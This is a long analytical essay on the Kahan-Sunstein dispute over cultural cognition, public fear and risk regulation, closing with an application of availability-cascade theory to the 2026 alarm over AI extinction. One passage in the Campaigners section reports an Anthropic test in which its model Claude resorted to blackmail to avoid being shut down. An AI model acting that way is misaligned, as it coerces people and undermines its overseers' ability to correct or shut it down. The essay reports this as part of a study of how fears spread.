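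An invented example shows how being good with numbers could increase disagreement. Suppose 200 towns ban a pesticide and 50 do not. Illness falls in 150 of the towns with the ban and rises in 50. In the others, it falls in 45 and rises in 5. Illness therefore fell in 75 per cent of the towns with the ban and 90 per cent of those without it, which doesn't suggest that the ban worked. Someone who can't do this calculation will probably think it did, whatever her politics, because 150 is much more than 45. Someone who can do it and dislikes the ban has a reason to look past that first impression, and she will find the right answer. An equally skilled supporter of the ban likes the first impression and may not check it.

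If the pattern is general, it is strong evidence against the view that cultural disagreement comes from lazy thinking, but weaker evidence against bounded rationality in the wider sense, which includes a lack of time and information. A clever person still can't check most of the science for herself, and she may be better than others at finding out what people like her are supposed to believe. The surveys also compare different people instead of making the same people think harder, so something else about careful thinkers, such as how much political news they read, might explain the result.

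A wider gap also doesn't show that both sides are becoming equally biased, because the gap would widen even if only one side were misusing its skill. On climate change, careful egalitarians may be moving towards what most scientists believe while careful individualists move away from it.

Kahan argues that if people reject facts that seem to threaten their way of life, governments should present those facts together with a policy that doesn't threaten it. Kahan and Braman's main example is tradable pollution permits, which let companies buy and sell the right to emit. They argue that this market solution made it easier for individualists to admit that air pollution was a problem, while egalitarians could see it as proof that the government took pollution seriously. They expected a plan to fight global warming with nuclear power to work similarly. Their account of the permits is plausible,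 but companies may also have accepted them simply because they were cheaper than the alternatives.

### Did Love Canal and Alar divide people by worldview?

Kahan's theory predicts that egalitarians and communitarians would have believed the alarms and that hierarchists and individualists would have resisted them. The survey Kahan and Braman describe can't test this directly, because it took place about fifteen years after the Alar scare and twenty-five after the Love Canal evacuations, and the closest question they report is about pollution in general. People who worry about pollution in general would probably have worried about a leaking dump, but this inference applies to strangers reacting to a news story, and the residents were in a different position.

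At Love Canal itself, the known division was between young families and their more sceptical older neighbours. The young parents may have been more egalitarian, but they also had more to lose, which explains the difference without reference to culture. Kahan and Braman also assume that citizens can't investigate a danger for themselves, so their main argument applies less well to residents, who could at least smell the fumes and see the sludge. But residents still had to rely on others to learn whether the chemicals caused miscarriages, the question on which they and the officials most disagreed.

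The residents' distrust is also a poor test of the theory. According to the theory, hierarchists should be the last to accept that the authorities have failed. But officials at Love Canal contradicted one another so often that even a person with great respect for authority would have had trouble deciding which one to believe.

The Alar scare may fit the theory even less well. Kahan lists food additives among the dangers that individualists tend to dismiss, so a large part of the country should have kept buying apples, yet demand collapsed. The collapse is limited evidence, because sales figures don't show who stopped buying, and shops and schools withdrew apples, so unworried individualists may have had none to buy. The 1996 law to protect children from pesticides is better evidence. Congress passed it unanimously, though hierarchists and individualists surely had representatives there. Danger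 to small children may be one of the few subjects on which worldviews matter little, or politicians may not have dared to vote no, as Kuran and Sunstein would expect.

The organisations that argued over Alar divided as the theory would predict, with an environmental group on one side and a group that campaigns against health scares on the other. But people start and join such organisations because they already hold those views, so the organisations' disagreement reveals little about the parents who were listening.

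Worldview may have had more influence on the experts. Kahan and Braman cite research by Slovic finding that toxicologists' cultural outlooks partly explained whether they thought animal studies could reliably identify chemicals that cause cancer in people. The dispute over Alar depended on that judgment. The study covered toxicologists' general attitudes, not their work on a particular chemical, so it doesn't show that anyone at the EPA or the NRDC chose a figure to suit a worldview. But when the evidence left several assumptions open, a scientist's values could have influenced which one seemed reasonable. Kahan and Slovic (2006) insist in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews pervade expert assessments as well as popular ones. If they do, a government that replaces public opinion with expert judgment may be exchanging one set of values for another, and it should at least ask its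 experts to publish each assumption so that others can see how much the answer depends on it.

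## Sunstein's reply: separating values from mistakes

Sunstein answered his critics in 2006 with *Misfearing*, published in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* as their critique. The title is his word for fearing small dangers and ignoring serious ones. He accepted that people with different values often disagree about risk. But he thought Kahan's survey showed less than Kahan claimed, and that familiar psychological and social processes could explain its results. He also denied that a false belief deserves more respect from lawmakers because it fits somebody's values.

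### Whether the survey measured beliefs or values

The survey asked people whether risks were "serious", and Sunstein objected that this word mixes fact and value. Suppose two people both expect a pesticide to kill ten Americans a year. One calls the risk serious because a company profits from deaths it could prevent. The other says it isn't, because car crashes kill thousands of times as many people. The survey would record a disagreement about risk, though they expect the same number of deaths. If many answers were like this, the survey showed that people with different values judge the same danger differently, not that they disagree about the facts.

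Some of Kahan's evidence avoids the problem. Whether gun control reduces violence is a factual question, though a hard one, and people with different worldviews answer it differently. The best evidence came later, from the experiment reported in *Motivated Numeracy*, which Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) describe in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, a philosophical assessment of the dispute. Participants read a table of results from a fictional study and said which conclusion it supported. When the study was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When it was about gun control, skill with numbers helped a great deal if the right answer suited the participant's politics, and little or not at all if it didn't. A person who misreads a table has made a factual mistake, so here values did affect a judgment of fact. But reading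 one table is a narrow task, and the experiment doesn't show how far values affect beliefs that people have held for years.

Sunstein's objection also counts against his own side. Christiansen and Hallsson point out that when people call something dangerous and demand action, they are usually expressing a policy preference, which combines a belief about the facts with a judgment of what matters. If the answer "serious" isn't proof that culture has changed someone's factual beliefs, then a public demand for action isn't proof that people have the facts wrong.

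Sunstein also argued that a fear might produce a worldview rather than result from it. Kahan had already doubted this, since fear of nuclear power was unlikely to change anyone's views on equality. The nanotechnology experiment gives stronger evidence against it, at least for new risks, because most participants knew almost nothing about the technology and so their opinions of it can't have shaped their worldviews. For a familiar danger such as pollution, influence could run in both directions, and researchers would have to question the same people before and after a scare to find out.

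### How many risks are "hot"

Sunstein argues that worldviews matter mainly for a few politically "hot" risks and that most dangers don't divide people by worldview. Later research supports him on the second point. Christiansen and Hallsson report that artificial sweeteners, food colourings, mobile phone radiation and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine cause no cultural conflict in the United States. On these subjects, people who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts, whatever their worldview, as bounded rationality predicts.

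Experts and the public can disagree widely about a risk even when culture doesn't divide the public. In a Pew Research Center survey, 37 per cent of American adults said genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 88 per cent of scientists. Christiansen and Hallsson count this among the subjects that don't divide Americans by worldview, though they think it probably does divide Europeans. The gap was smaller on global warming, with half of adults and 87 per cent of scientists saying that human activity was warming the planet. But 79 per cent of liberal Democrats said this, compared with only 15 per cent of conservative Republicans. Ignorance and mental shortcuts could account for much of the disagreement over food, but they don't explain why people divide so sharply by politics over the climate.

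A critic can accept that few risks are culturally charged and still think those risks deserve most of the attention. Governments rarely have to overrule an angry public about less charged risks, such as sweeteners. Christiansen and Hallsson find that culturally charged risks make up a disproportionate share of the cases in which experts and part of the public disagree, so Sunstein's explanation may work best for the risks that cause the least disagreement.

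Risks can also become divisive over time. Global warming wasn't especially divisive in the early 1990s. The vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, apparently became a cultural issue only after its manufacturer made a series of missteps. These cases pose a problem for Kahan as well as for Sunstein, because Americans already had their worldviews before either subject divided them. Something else must explain the timing, and Christiansen and Hallsson say that researchers largely don't know what it is. One possible explanation is an availability cascade. A campaign or a company's mistakes could turn an obscure danger into a public cause, and people's worldviews would then affect which side they took.

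### What Sunstein thinks culture consists of

Sunstein then argued that "culture" is a name for more ordinary processes. He attributed cultural differences largely to social influence and to normative bias, his term for reading facts in a way that suits one's moral commitments. He also thought that groups compete for status through their positions on risk.

A man in a town full of hunters might believe, for all of these reasons, that guns in the home are safe. Nearly everyone he talks to says so, and he takes their agreement as evidence, although most of them got the belief from one another. He thinks people have a right to own guns, so he looks harder for faults in a study of gun accidents than in a study of burglaries that guns prevented. He would also lose standing among his friends if he admitted that city people who look down on hunters were right. Sunstein regards such reasoning as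 a form of bounded rationality, because it leads people with limited information to confident beliefs that the evidence doesn't support.

Kahan and Braman had already described nearly the same processes, so they and Sunstein largely agree about how the man comes to his belief. They disagree about whether this description makes culture unnecessary as an explanation. Social influence explains why a hunter believes what other hunters believe, but not the clusters of opinion on unrelated dangers that Kahan and Braman had pointed out. Sunstein also can't say that one cultural group relies more on shortcuts. Christiansen and Hallsson note that this group would then disagree with scientists about everything, whereas the people who doubt global warming tend to be closer to scientific opinion on the safety of nuclear power.

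Normative bias comes closer to explaining these clusters, because one moral commitment can affect beliefs about many dangers. But we then need to explain which commitments people hold and why, and worldviews were supposed to do that. Kahan wrote in the comments on his post that nothing in Sunstein's theory explains how worldviews form, since a defect in reasoning might distort a belief about cancer but would hardly produce a preference for equality. He admitted that he couldn't explain it either. Douglas and Wildavsky had suggested that a society needs people of every outlook to sustain itself, but Kahan didn't find that explanation very satisfying.

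### Whether cultural cognition is bounded rationality

Kahan and Slovic replied in a seven-page rejoinder. In their summary of it, they separate two questions that they think Sunstein had conflated. The first is whether the biases of bounded rationality explain cultural cognition, and they answer no. The second is whether the law should give weight to beliefs that people form through cultural cognition, and they answer "sometimes". The answers don't depend on each other as much as the debate suggests, because whether a belief is true doesn't depend only on how carefully the person reasoned.

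The dispute over the first question depends partly on what "bounded rationality" means. Christiansen and Hallsson use it for the theory that people aim at accurate beliefs but err because they accept quick intuitions without checking them. On that theory, people would see many of their errors if they thought for longer. The research that followed *Misfearing* is strong evidence against this explanation of hot risks, because it found the widest disagreement among the people most inclined to think carefully. But Christiansen and Hallsson acknowledge in a footnote that the term can also cover a lack of information and social processes such as informational cascades, which can affect careful thinkers too.

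The narrower question matters for policy because it affects how a government can justify overruling people. If a fear comes from haste, officials can say they are acting on the view citizens would hold after reflection. But if reflection would only make citizens more certain of what they already believe, officials would have to argue that the evidence supports the policy even if most people would never accept it, which is harder to defend in a democracy.

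In his 2016 account of the research, *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan considers the question resolved in his favour, though he acknowledges that most decision scientists had by then adopted a view like Sunstein's. He has been more cautious about the theory as a whole. According to a 2014 Cultural Cognition Project post, he would like people to keep calling it a conjecture, and never "proven", however much evidence accumulates.

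By 2016 Kahan had gone further, arguing that people who adopt their group's beliefs about a public danger are often behaving rationally. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so she and her family face the same danger whether she is right or wrong. But her opinion has come to show which side she is on. If she disagrees with her friends and relatives, she may lose people she depends on for affection and practical help. So it is in her interest to believe what they do, and if she is clever she will be good at finding reasons for it.

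Kahan calls the result the "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the common pasture that farmers ruin because each gains by grazing one more animal. It makes sense for each person to protect their own standing, but when everyone does so, voters and politicians take much longer to accept the best evidence about dangers they all face.

Kahan's argument assumes that people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. Suppose a better climate policy would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, and one citizen's vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about. If she counts only her own benefit, an accurate opinion about the policy is worth a hundredth of a cent to her. If she cares equally about everyone affected, it is worth $10,000, and she has a good reason to risk an argument with her friends. Many people who take an interest in politics say they do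 it for the sake of others, and Kahan's reasoning is weaker for them.

In this argument, a belief can also be "rational" because it benefits the person who holds it. A man may keep his friends by believing that a waste dump is harmless, but his friendships are not evidence about the dump. Kahan's answer to Sunstein about where such beliefs come from therefore weakens the case for letting them guide the law. A legislature has some reason to respect a citizen's idea of a good society, but much less reason to act on her opinion about leukaemia if she holds it because it keeps her on good terms with her neighbours.

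This later position brings Kahan close to the 1999 theory of cascades. In a reputational cascade, too, people do what is sensible for themselves but together produce a bad result. Kuran and Sunstein were mostly describing people who conceal their doubts, while Kahan describes people who lose their doubts or never have any. An anonymous poll could reveal concealed doubts, but there would be none to reveal if people believed what they said.

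### Kahan's case for listening to public fears

Kahan and his co-authors did not claim that the majority is always right about danger. Their case for giving public judgments of risk some weight in law has four premises:

1. When a risk is politically contested, people judge it partly by what a law against the activity would say about their values.
2. An official who dismisses such a judgment as irrational is therefore dismissing values as well as beliefs.
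3. Experts may know more than other people about how many will die, but they have no special competence to say what kind of society the law should favour.
4. In a democracy, that choice belongs to citizens.

Officials should therefore give weight to public fears at least sometimes, including fears that experts consider exaggerated. Kahan added in 2008 that feelings about risk respond to education and discussion, so a government can listen to them without accepting them as they stand. *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions* (2008), which discusses his article, judges that he successfully challenged Sunstein's view of emotions as biases. It recalls the presidential debate in which Michael Dukakis was asked whether he would want the death penalty for the killer if his wife were raped and murdered. His calm answer became notorious because people thought he ought to have felt something. The example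 shows that a lack of feeling can be a failure of judgment, but a person can feel what the occasion calls for and still be wrong about the odds.

Sunstein does not dispute the last two premises. Kahan's second premise is the weak one, as an example adapted from Christiansen and Hallsson shows. Suppose a group wants to ban a chemical because it wrongly believes the chemical causes cancer. If the group would drop its demand on learning the truth, officials who leave the chemical on sale are acting in line with its values. Now suppose the officials ban the chemical for some other reason but announce that it doesn't cause cancer. Under Kahan's second premise, they have still overridden the group's values by rejecting a belief that expresses those values, even though the group got the ban it wanted. Christiansen and Hallsson reasonably find this strange.

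Kahan and Slovic partly conceded this point. According to Christiansen and Hallsson, they admitted in their rejoinder to "a fair measure of ambivalence" about when culturally formed beliefs deserve respect. They also wrote that if the original review seemed to require respect for every such belief, however misguided, then "we overstated our position". But they still held that a commitment to democracy forbids officials to dismiss public perceptions as mere products of bounded rationality.

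In 2005 Kahan also wrote that public judgments of risk might sometimes deserve no influence because the values behind them are unjust. Some people, for example, want strict drug laws because such laws mark drug users as deviant. The review had conceded that cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of keeping such contests over values out of the law, and Kahan playfully suggested that this was Sunstein's "secret ambition". But the method could also hide a choice of values without avoiding it, because an agency that sets a price on a life or decides whose losses to count has already taken a position.

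### Sunstein's rule and his concessions

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders." He defended this rule in his 2006 reply. *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?* quotes him there as saying that ignoring "people's errors of fact" is "hardly undemocratic".

One of Sunstein's examples is a risk that people believe to be 1 in 500,000 when it is really 1 in 500. If a million people face it, they expect two deaths, but two thousand will die. A government that deferred to their estimate would let nearly all of those people die because of a mistake that nobody would defend after seeing the evidence. The example also shows that Sunstein's programme requires officials to act when citizens aren't frightened enough, though critics often describe it as a way of overruling frightened citizens.

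Even here, the facts alone don't determine which law to pass. If the danger comes from a sport, a government might only need to tell people the true figure and let them decide, whereas telling a factory's neighbours the figure wouldn't protect them. The correct figure shows that the problem is serious, but the choice between a warning and a ban depends on how much people value their freedom to take risks.

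Sunstein also uses the example of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, which shows what separating values from mistakes would involve. A driver who opposes the limit and commutes twenty miles each way, 240 days a year, would save about 27 hours a year by driving at 65. Suppose that the higher speed would also raise his yearly chance of dying in a crash by 1 in 40,000. If he opposes the limit because he thinks it saves no lives, he is making a factual mistake and officials can disregard his opposition. If he knows the figure and would rather have the 27 hours, he is stating a value, and officials should count it along with the value that other road users place on not being hit by him.

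Cultural cognition complicates the example because the driver's reasons may not be independent. If he resents government control, he may doubt the safety figures because he dislikes what they would justify. He may not know whether the resentment or the doubt came first. But his doubt is still a factual mistake, even if it comes from a value he is entitled to express at an election.

Sunstein conceded a good deal about what counts as a value, accepting that officials may have reason to care who bears a risk, whether the damage would be irreversible, and whether it could be catastrophic. These are among the main qualities that Slovic had accused experts of leaving out. A regulator who followed *Misfearing* could therefore spend more on a danger to one poor neighbourhood than on an equal danger spread across a country. Much of the remaining dispute was over whether a mistaken belief about the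 size of a risk should carry any weight.

Sunstein also accepted that fear is itself a harm, so even an unfounded fear can affect policy, though not because the belief behind it deserves respect. Suppose that cleaning up a harmless site would cost $10 million, and that 50,000 people living nearby would each pay $300 to stop worrying about it. Their relief is worth $15 million, so the clean-up passes a cost-benefit test even though it prevents no illness. Officials should first see whether honest information would relieve the worry for less money. That might not have worked at Love Canal, where many residents no longer believed officials.

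Counting fear as a cost creates a problem for Sunstein, because the more frightened people are, the more it is worth spending to calm them. An availability entrepreneur who spreads a false alarm therefore strengthens the economic case for the measures he wants. A government could discourage this by refusing to count unfounded fear, but it would then ignore real distress among people who did nothing to start the alarm.

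### Whether officials can tell a value from a mistake

Sunstein's rule doesn't cover beliefs that are neither values nor blunders. Some of these beliefs are true, and others are reasonable guesses about questions that scientists haven't settled. Christiansen and Hallsson propose using science to set the boundary, so that a government need not respond to a belief that conflicts with established facts. They add that scientists often can't give a single answer. If the evidence is compatible with two answers that would justify different policies, scientific expertise doesn't entitle anyone to choose between them, and public judgments may play a part in the choice.

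This exception is large and covers Alar, because the estimates depended heavily on assumptions nobody could check. A parent who accepted the NRDC's figure wasn't contradicting an established fact, unlike someone who thought a bottle of apple juice belonged in a toxic waste dump. Timing also matters, since a Love Canal resident who believed the leaked report of chromosome damage in May 1980 had a better excuse than one who still believed it after the 1984 study.

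Even where the facts are clear, officials need to know what people would want if they accepted those facts. Christiansen and Hallsson think this is the most plausible reading of Sunstein's rule, and they find it attractive. But showing that a demand rests on a mistake is much easier than discovering what people would want instead. A resident who learns that her basement is safe might drop her demand for a new house, or she might still want to leave because nobody will buy her current one.

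Sunstein prefers to separate values from mistakes with cost-benefit analysis. The analyst relies on scientists to estimate the size of a risk, and measures its importance by what people will pay to avoid it. If people will pay $50 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the analyst values preventing one death at $5 million. Combining the scientists' estimate with this value is supposed to yield the policy that people would choose if they knew the facts.

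Sunstein's own experiments with arsenic show that the second step can fail badly. Students at Chicago who read a plain description offered an average of $194 to remove a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies that preventing one case is worth about $19 million. Students at Harvard who read a vivid description offered $212 to remove a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, which implies $212 million per case. Others at Harvard who read the same vivid description offered $250 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies only $25 million. An analyst who took values from such answers would reintroduce probability neglect into the analysis.

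Agencies can instead use the labour market to measure how much extra people are paid for dangerous work. Those figures come from real decisions, but they reflect risks that workers accepted in return for money. A roofer's wages don't show what a family would demand for having chemical waste buried under its home without its knowledge. Christiansen and Hallsson note that surveys asking people to put a price on safety often produce "protest" answers, in which people offer nothing, name an absurd sum or refuse to reply because they don't think the matter should have a price. Analysts usually discard these answers, so their estimates leave out the values of people who object to treating safety as something to buy.

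Christiansen and Hallsson call the result the "responsiveness dilemma". A government that follows public demands will act on some false beliefs, while one that leaves decisions to analysts will neglect some values. They think that Kahan and his colleagues were largely right to distrust cost-benefit analysis, but that its main problems would exist even without cultural cognition.

The original review had argued that people wouldn't abandon their demands after learning they had the facts wrong, because their deeper commitments would still support the same policy. Kahan quotes James Madison, who was more hopeful and wanted a "temperate and respectable body of citizens" to hold up measures that people would later regret, until they had time to reason. Madison's proposal assumes that people will change their minds. If the review is right that they won't, their current demands are a fair guide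 to what they would demand with better information, and officials should pay attention to them.

Christiansen and Hallsson reply that this goes beyond the evidence. Some experiments have reduced people's bias, and when participants moved closer together on the facts, they also moved closer on policy. A demand that no fact could change might also be a bad one. If people who dislike regulation accepted that a factory's emissions were severely harming its neighbours' health but still opposed any limit, they would be showing a disregard for those neighbours that they could previously hide behind doubts about the science. Egalitarians who still wanted to restrict the factory after accepting that it was harmless would be showing hostility to business itself.

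This is persuasive for extreme cases, but in most real disputes the danger is neither severe nor zero. Someone who learns that a risk is a third of what she feared may reasonably still want the same rule, because she thinks health should come well ahead of profit. People may also have other grounds for a demand, such as the unfairness of the Love Canal boundary. Reassuring test results could not have removed that unfairness.

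People's values may also change with their beliefs. Someone who discovers that a company she trusted has poisoned a river may stop thinking that business should regulate itself. An analyst who combines her old values with the new facts would then recommend a policy she no longer wants. Christiansen and Hallsson accept that this would be another fault in cost-benefit analysis, but it gives officials no reason to follow her original demand, which she would no longer make either.

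They think the best approach is to bring together people with different views, give them the evidence, let them argue, and see what they want afterwards. Kahan and his colleagues had recommended something similar. People can reach conclusions they didn't expect in such a discussion, which a calculation from their earlier answers would not allow for. But a small group that has spent several days on the evidence may no longer think like the public it came from, and a government would still have to persuade everyone else.

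Kahan's advice to pair unwelcome facts with policies that suit people's worldviews could make that easier. In a later experiment, people with hierarchical and individualist views were more willing to accept evidence about climate change after reading that geoengineering, or using technology to alter the climate, would be part of the solution. Christiansen and Hallsson think this is a good way to help people agree on facts, but they are wary of using it to win consent to a law. Kahan's own example is French abortion law, which allowed abortion only in an "emergency" to satisfy conservatives. The law didn't define the word, and no one could question a woman's declaration that she was in one. Conservatives accepted the law, though in practice it gave them almost nothing they had asked for.

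## Whether AI concern has spread as an availability cascade

In September 2026 Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at the business magazine Fortune, applied Kuran and Sunstein's theory to a newer fear, that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Other writers had already called that fear a panic, which implies that it is unjustified. The term "availability cascade" does not imply this, because a cascade can spread a true belief as well as a false one, so whether the term fits depends on how the fear spread.

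### Who has used the term

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why one researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic had alarmed so many people when similar warnings had not. One explanation he offered, which he called less comfortable, was an availability cascade. He did not use the term to dismiss the alarm, noting that a cascade can amplify a true warning, but he concluded that the size of the audience didn't make this warning more credible than earlier ones.

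The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent critic of alarm about AI, calls the availability cascade the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. He does not mention AI in *Availability Cascades*. He argues that nobody can judge how important a topic is from the size or absence of a cascade. He also counts start-up founders as availability entrepreneurs, since their job is to get everyone talking about a product. If he is right, the theory applies to excitement about AI as much as to fear of it.

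According to paddo (2026) in the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the reaction to the resignation a "preference cascade". The idea is close to Kuran's work on people who hide their opinions. In a preference cascade, people start to voice a view they already hold once they see others doing so, whereas in an availability cascade they can acquire a belief they didn't have before. Both could have happened in the same week, with AI researchers voicing views they already held and their readers acquiring new ones.

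People more often speak loosely of contagion, usually to dismiss the concern. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill titled his response to the resignation "The contagion of fear", and Willison (2026) quotes his complaint that experts were abusing the public's trust with vague claims. Months earlier, in *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, Briggs had described fear of AI as the latest in an endless line of panics. Neither traces how the fear spread from person to person. Academic work that applies Kuran and Sunstein's term to AI concern, or argues against doing so, is hard to find.

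### The resignation and its audience

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a large AI model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. In the first of his seven posts, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the third, he said that those building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

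Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, replied within minutes that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried, Fortune (2026) reported.

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's audience with those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI with a similar warning in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Fortune disclosed that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the article and that an editor checked the article, so the figures are worth checking again. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and paddo support the figure for Coxon. Paddo also gives nearly the same figures as Lichtenberg for Leike and Sharma, but he cites Fortune's coverage elsewhere in his post and may not have checked them separately.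 Rubacek's Epoch Times article *The World Is In Peril* (2026) gives a much higher figure for Sharma. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces X's own counter for Coxon's third post.

| Post | Views | When counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, 2026 | About 1 million | After 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, 2026 | More than 14 million | By 23 February | Rubacek |
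| Coxon, first post | More than 115 million | 9 September | Axios |
| Coxon, first post | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |
| Coxon, third post | 24.1 million | About 10 September | Zeteo |

Coxon reached far more people than his predecessors by any of these counts, but the size of the gap depends on when the views were counted. After two days he had about a hundred times as many views as Sharma. If Rubacek's figure is right, his later total was about twelve times Sharma's.

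The largest figures also belong to a post that doesn't mention extinction. Axios quoted Coxon's sentence about AI killing everyone as if it came from the post with 115 million views, but it came from the third post, which had a much smaller audience. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views, and the total includes people who dismissed Coxon as well as people who became afraid.

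### A trigger that had failed before

A cascade needs a trigger, and Coxon's thread is an obvious candidate, but it is harder to explain why this warning worked. By Lichtenberg's count it was at least the fifth notable warning of its kind since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, had signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Most of these people were more senior than Coxon, and they said much the same thing.

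This pattern fits Kuran and Sunstein's theory, in which the same facts can produce either alarm or calm. Lichtenberg adds that whether a post goes viral may depend on something as mundane as the timing of X's algorithm. But the pattern would look the same if people had ignored the earlier warnings because they had less reason to believe them at the time.

Coxon's thread also can't have triggered AI concern in general, so any cascade in September was about extinction. In Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted that spring, AI harming politics ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

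### Whether people learned the fear from one another

Coxon's post could have worried millions of readers directly, without their frightening one another. The evidence that alarm also passed from reader to reader is only anecdotal. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* reports that suddenly everyone was talking about AI killing us, and that the writer's mother had texted to ask why the researcher would say such a thing. She had evidently heard about Coxon already and wanted a better-informed opinion. Asking for one could start an informational cascade, but it is also how a sensible person checks a rumour. The 164,000 reposts that paddo counted show that people passed the warning on, but not that it frightened those who received it. X's algorithm also shows posts to users whose friends never shared them.

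Paddo thinks the thread spread so widely because Coxon's colleagues confirmed it, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* likewise says that Hubinger's supportive reply made the warning far more explosive. Someone who knows little about AI has good reason to take notice when several people who build it agree, and more reason if the builders reached their opinions independently.

Several warnings are much stronger evidence when the people giving them reached their views independently. Suppose a reader starts out 1 per cent sure that the danger is serious, and thinks an insider is twice as likely to warn of it if it is serious as if it isn't. One warning should make her about 2 per cent sure. Ten independent warnings should make her about 91 per cent sure, because each doubles the odds. But if nine of the ten insiders had adopted the first one's opinion, she should still be only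 about 2 per cent sure, even though she would see the same number of warnings.

The opinions of AI researchers probably fall between these extremes. Hubinger has spent his career on the problem, so he was not copying Coxon. But Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that people outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly describe the staff as working with a "religious energy", and he thinks life inside such a company distorts anyone's sense of technical progress. A belief could have spread among colleagues there for years before the public heard of it. Marks's remark about seniority fits this account, because senior staff have spent longer among worried colleagues, but it fits equally well if senior staff know more.

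Researchers could study the public side of this by asking a sample of people when they first heard the warning, from whom, and how worried that person seemed. They could also show participants Coxon's post with either a high or a low number of likes. If those shown the high number became more worried than those shown the low number, they would be responding to other people's reactions, since the post would be the same.

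### Pressure on people who disagreed

Kuran and Sunstein thought doubters at Love Canal kept quiet to avoid looking callous, but Coxon's critics spoke openly. Within a week, Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, had called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". Lambert considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. Cantrill wanted to hear from somebody who actually knew about biological weapons. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained of AI hysteria. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, though he found the account of the companies plausible and disturbing.

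So much open disagreement counts against a strong reputational cascade among commentators. It should also have made dissent easier for everyone else, as a single dissenter did in Asch's experiment. But commentators often gain readers by disagreeing, so we would least expect them to hide their doubts. Senators are in a different position. The Republican Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and Lambert suspects that other politicians were joining a popular cause. He may be right, but there is no record of what any of them thought in private.

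Coxon described pressure in the opposite direction for people inside AI companies. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, as quoted in Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If so, concern about reputation had been suppressing the alarm until people stopped holding back in September, which is what Mowshowitz's term describes.

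Yet much of this belief had been public for years. Hinton, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all put numbers on the chance of catastrophe, and the signatories of the July letter had used their names. Hubinger was blunter than most, but his opinion was already known. Coxon's account of private conversations also rests on his word alone, although none of the senior colleagues who answered him in public is known to have contradicted it. Marks wrote that he was speaking in a personal capacity, which suggests some caution about his employer, but any employee might do the same.

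Kuran and Sunstein proposed polls that collect both anonymous and signed answers. Such a poll could show whether staff at AI companies are hiding fear or hiding doubt. A similar poll of legislators could show whether Lambert's suspicion is correct.

### Campaigners

The evidence is strongest for availability entrepreneurs. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that campaign or comment on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. Coxon must have spoken to the newspaper beforehand. Lambert suspects Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the word, but considers this normal for anyone leaving a job with a message, and thinks nobody expected such a large response. Coxon then gave interviews to several news organisations, including one on Fox News.

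Longtime campaigners took advantage of the attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed celebrating the day as "Coxon Day". He had spent years trying to convince the public of the danger, with little success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill to pause AI development.

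A clearer statement of intent comes from before the resignation. Anthropic had run a test in which its AI model, Claude, resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. A member of the company's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" and to make the risk salient to policymakers, as quoted in another post by Willison. This is very close to what Kuran and Sunstein say availability entrepreneurs do. It resembles the NRDC's plan for publicising Alar, except that Anthropic's researchers first created the example themselves. The result could still be informative, just as a car crash test staged for cameras can still show that passengers would be hurt.

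Critics suspect that AI companies have a commercial motive for encouraging fear. BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) describes a theory that talk of apocalypse makes their products sound powerful, raises their share prices and distracts from harm that AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender called such talk part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Axios reports that some people interpreted Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

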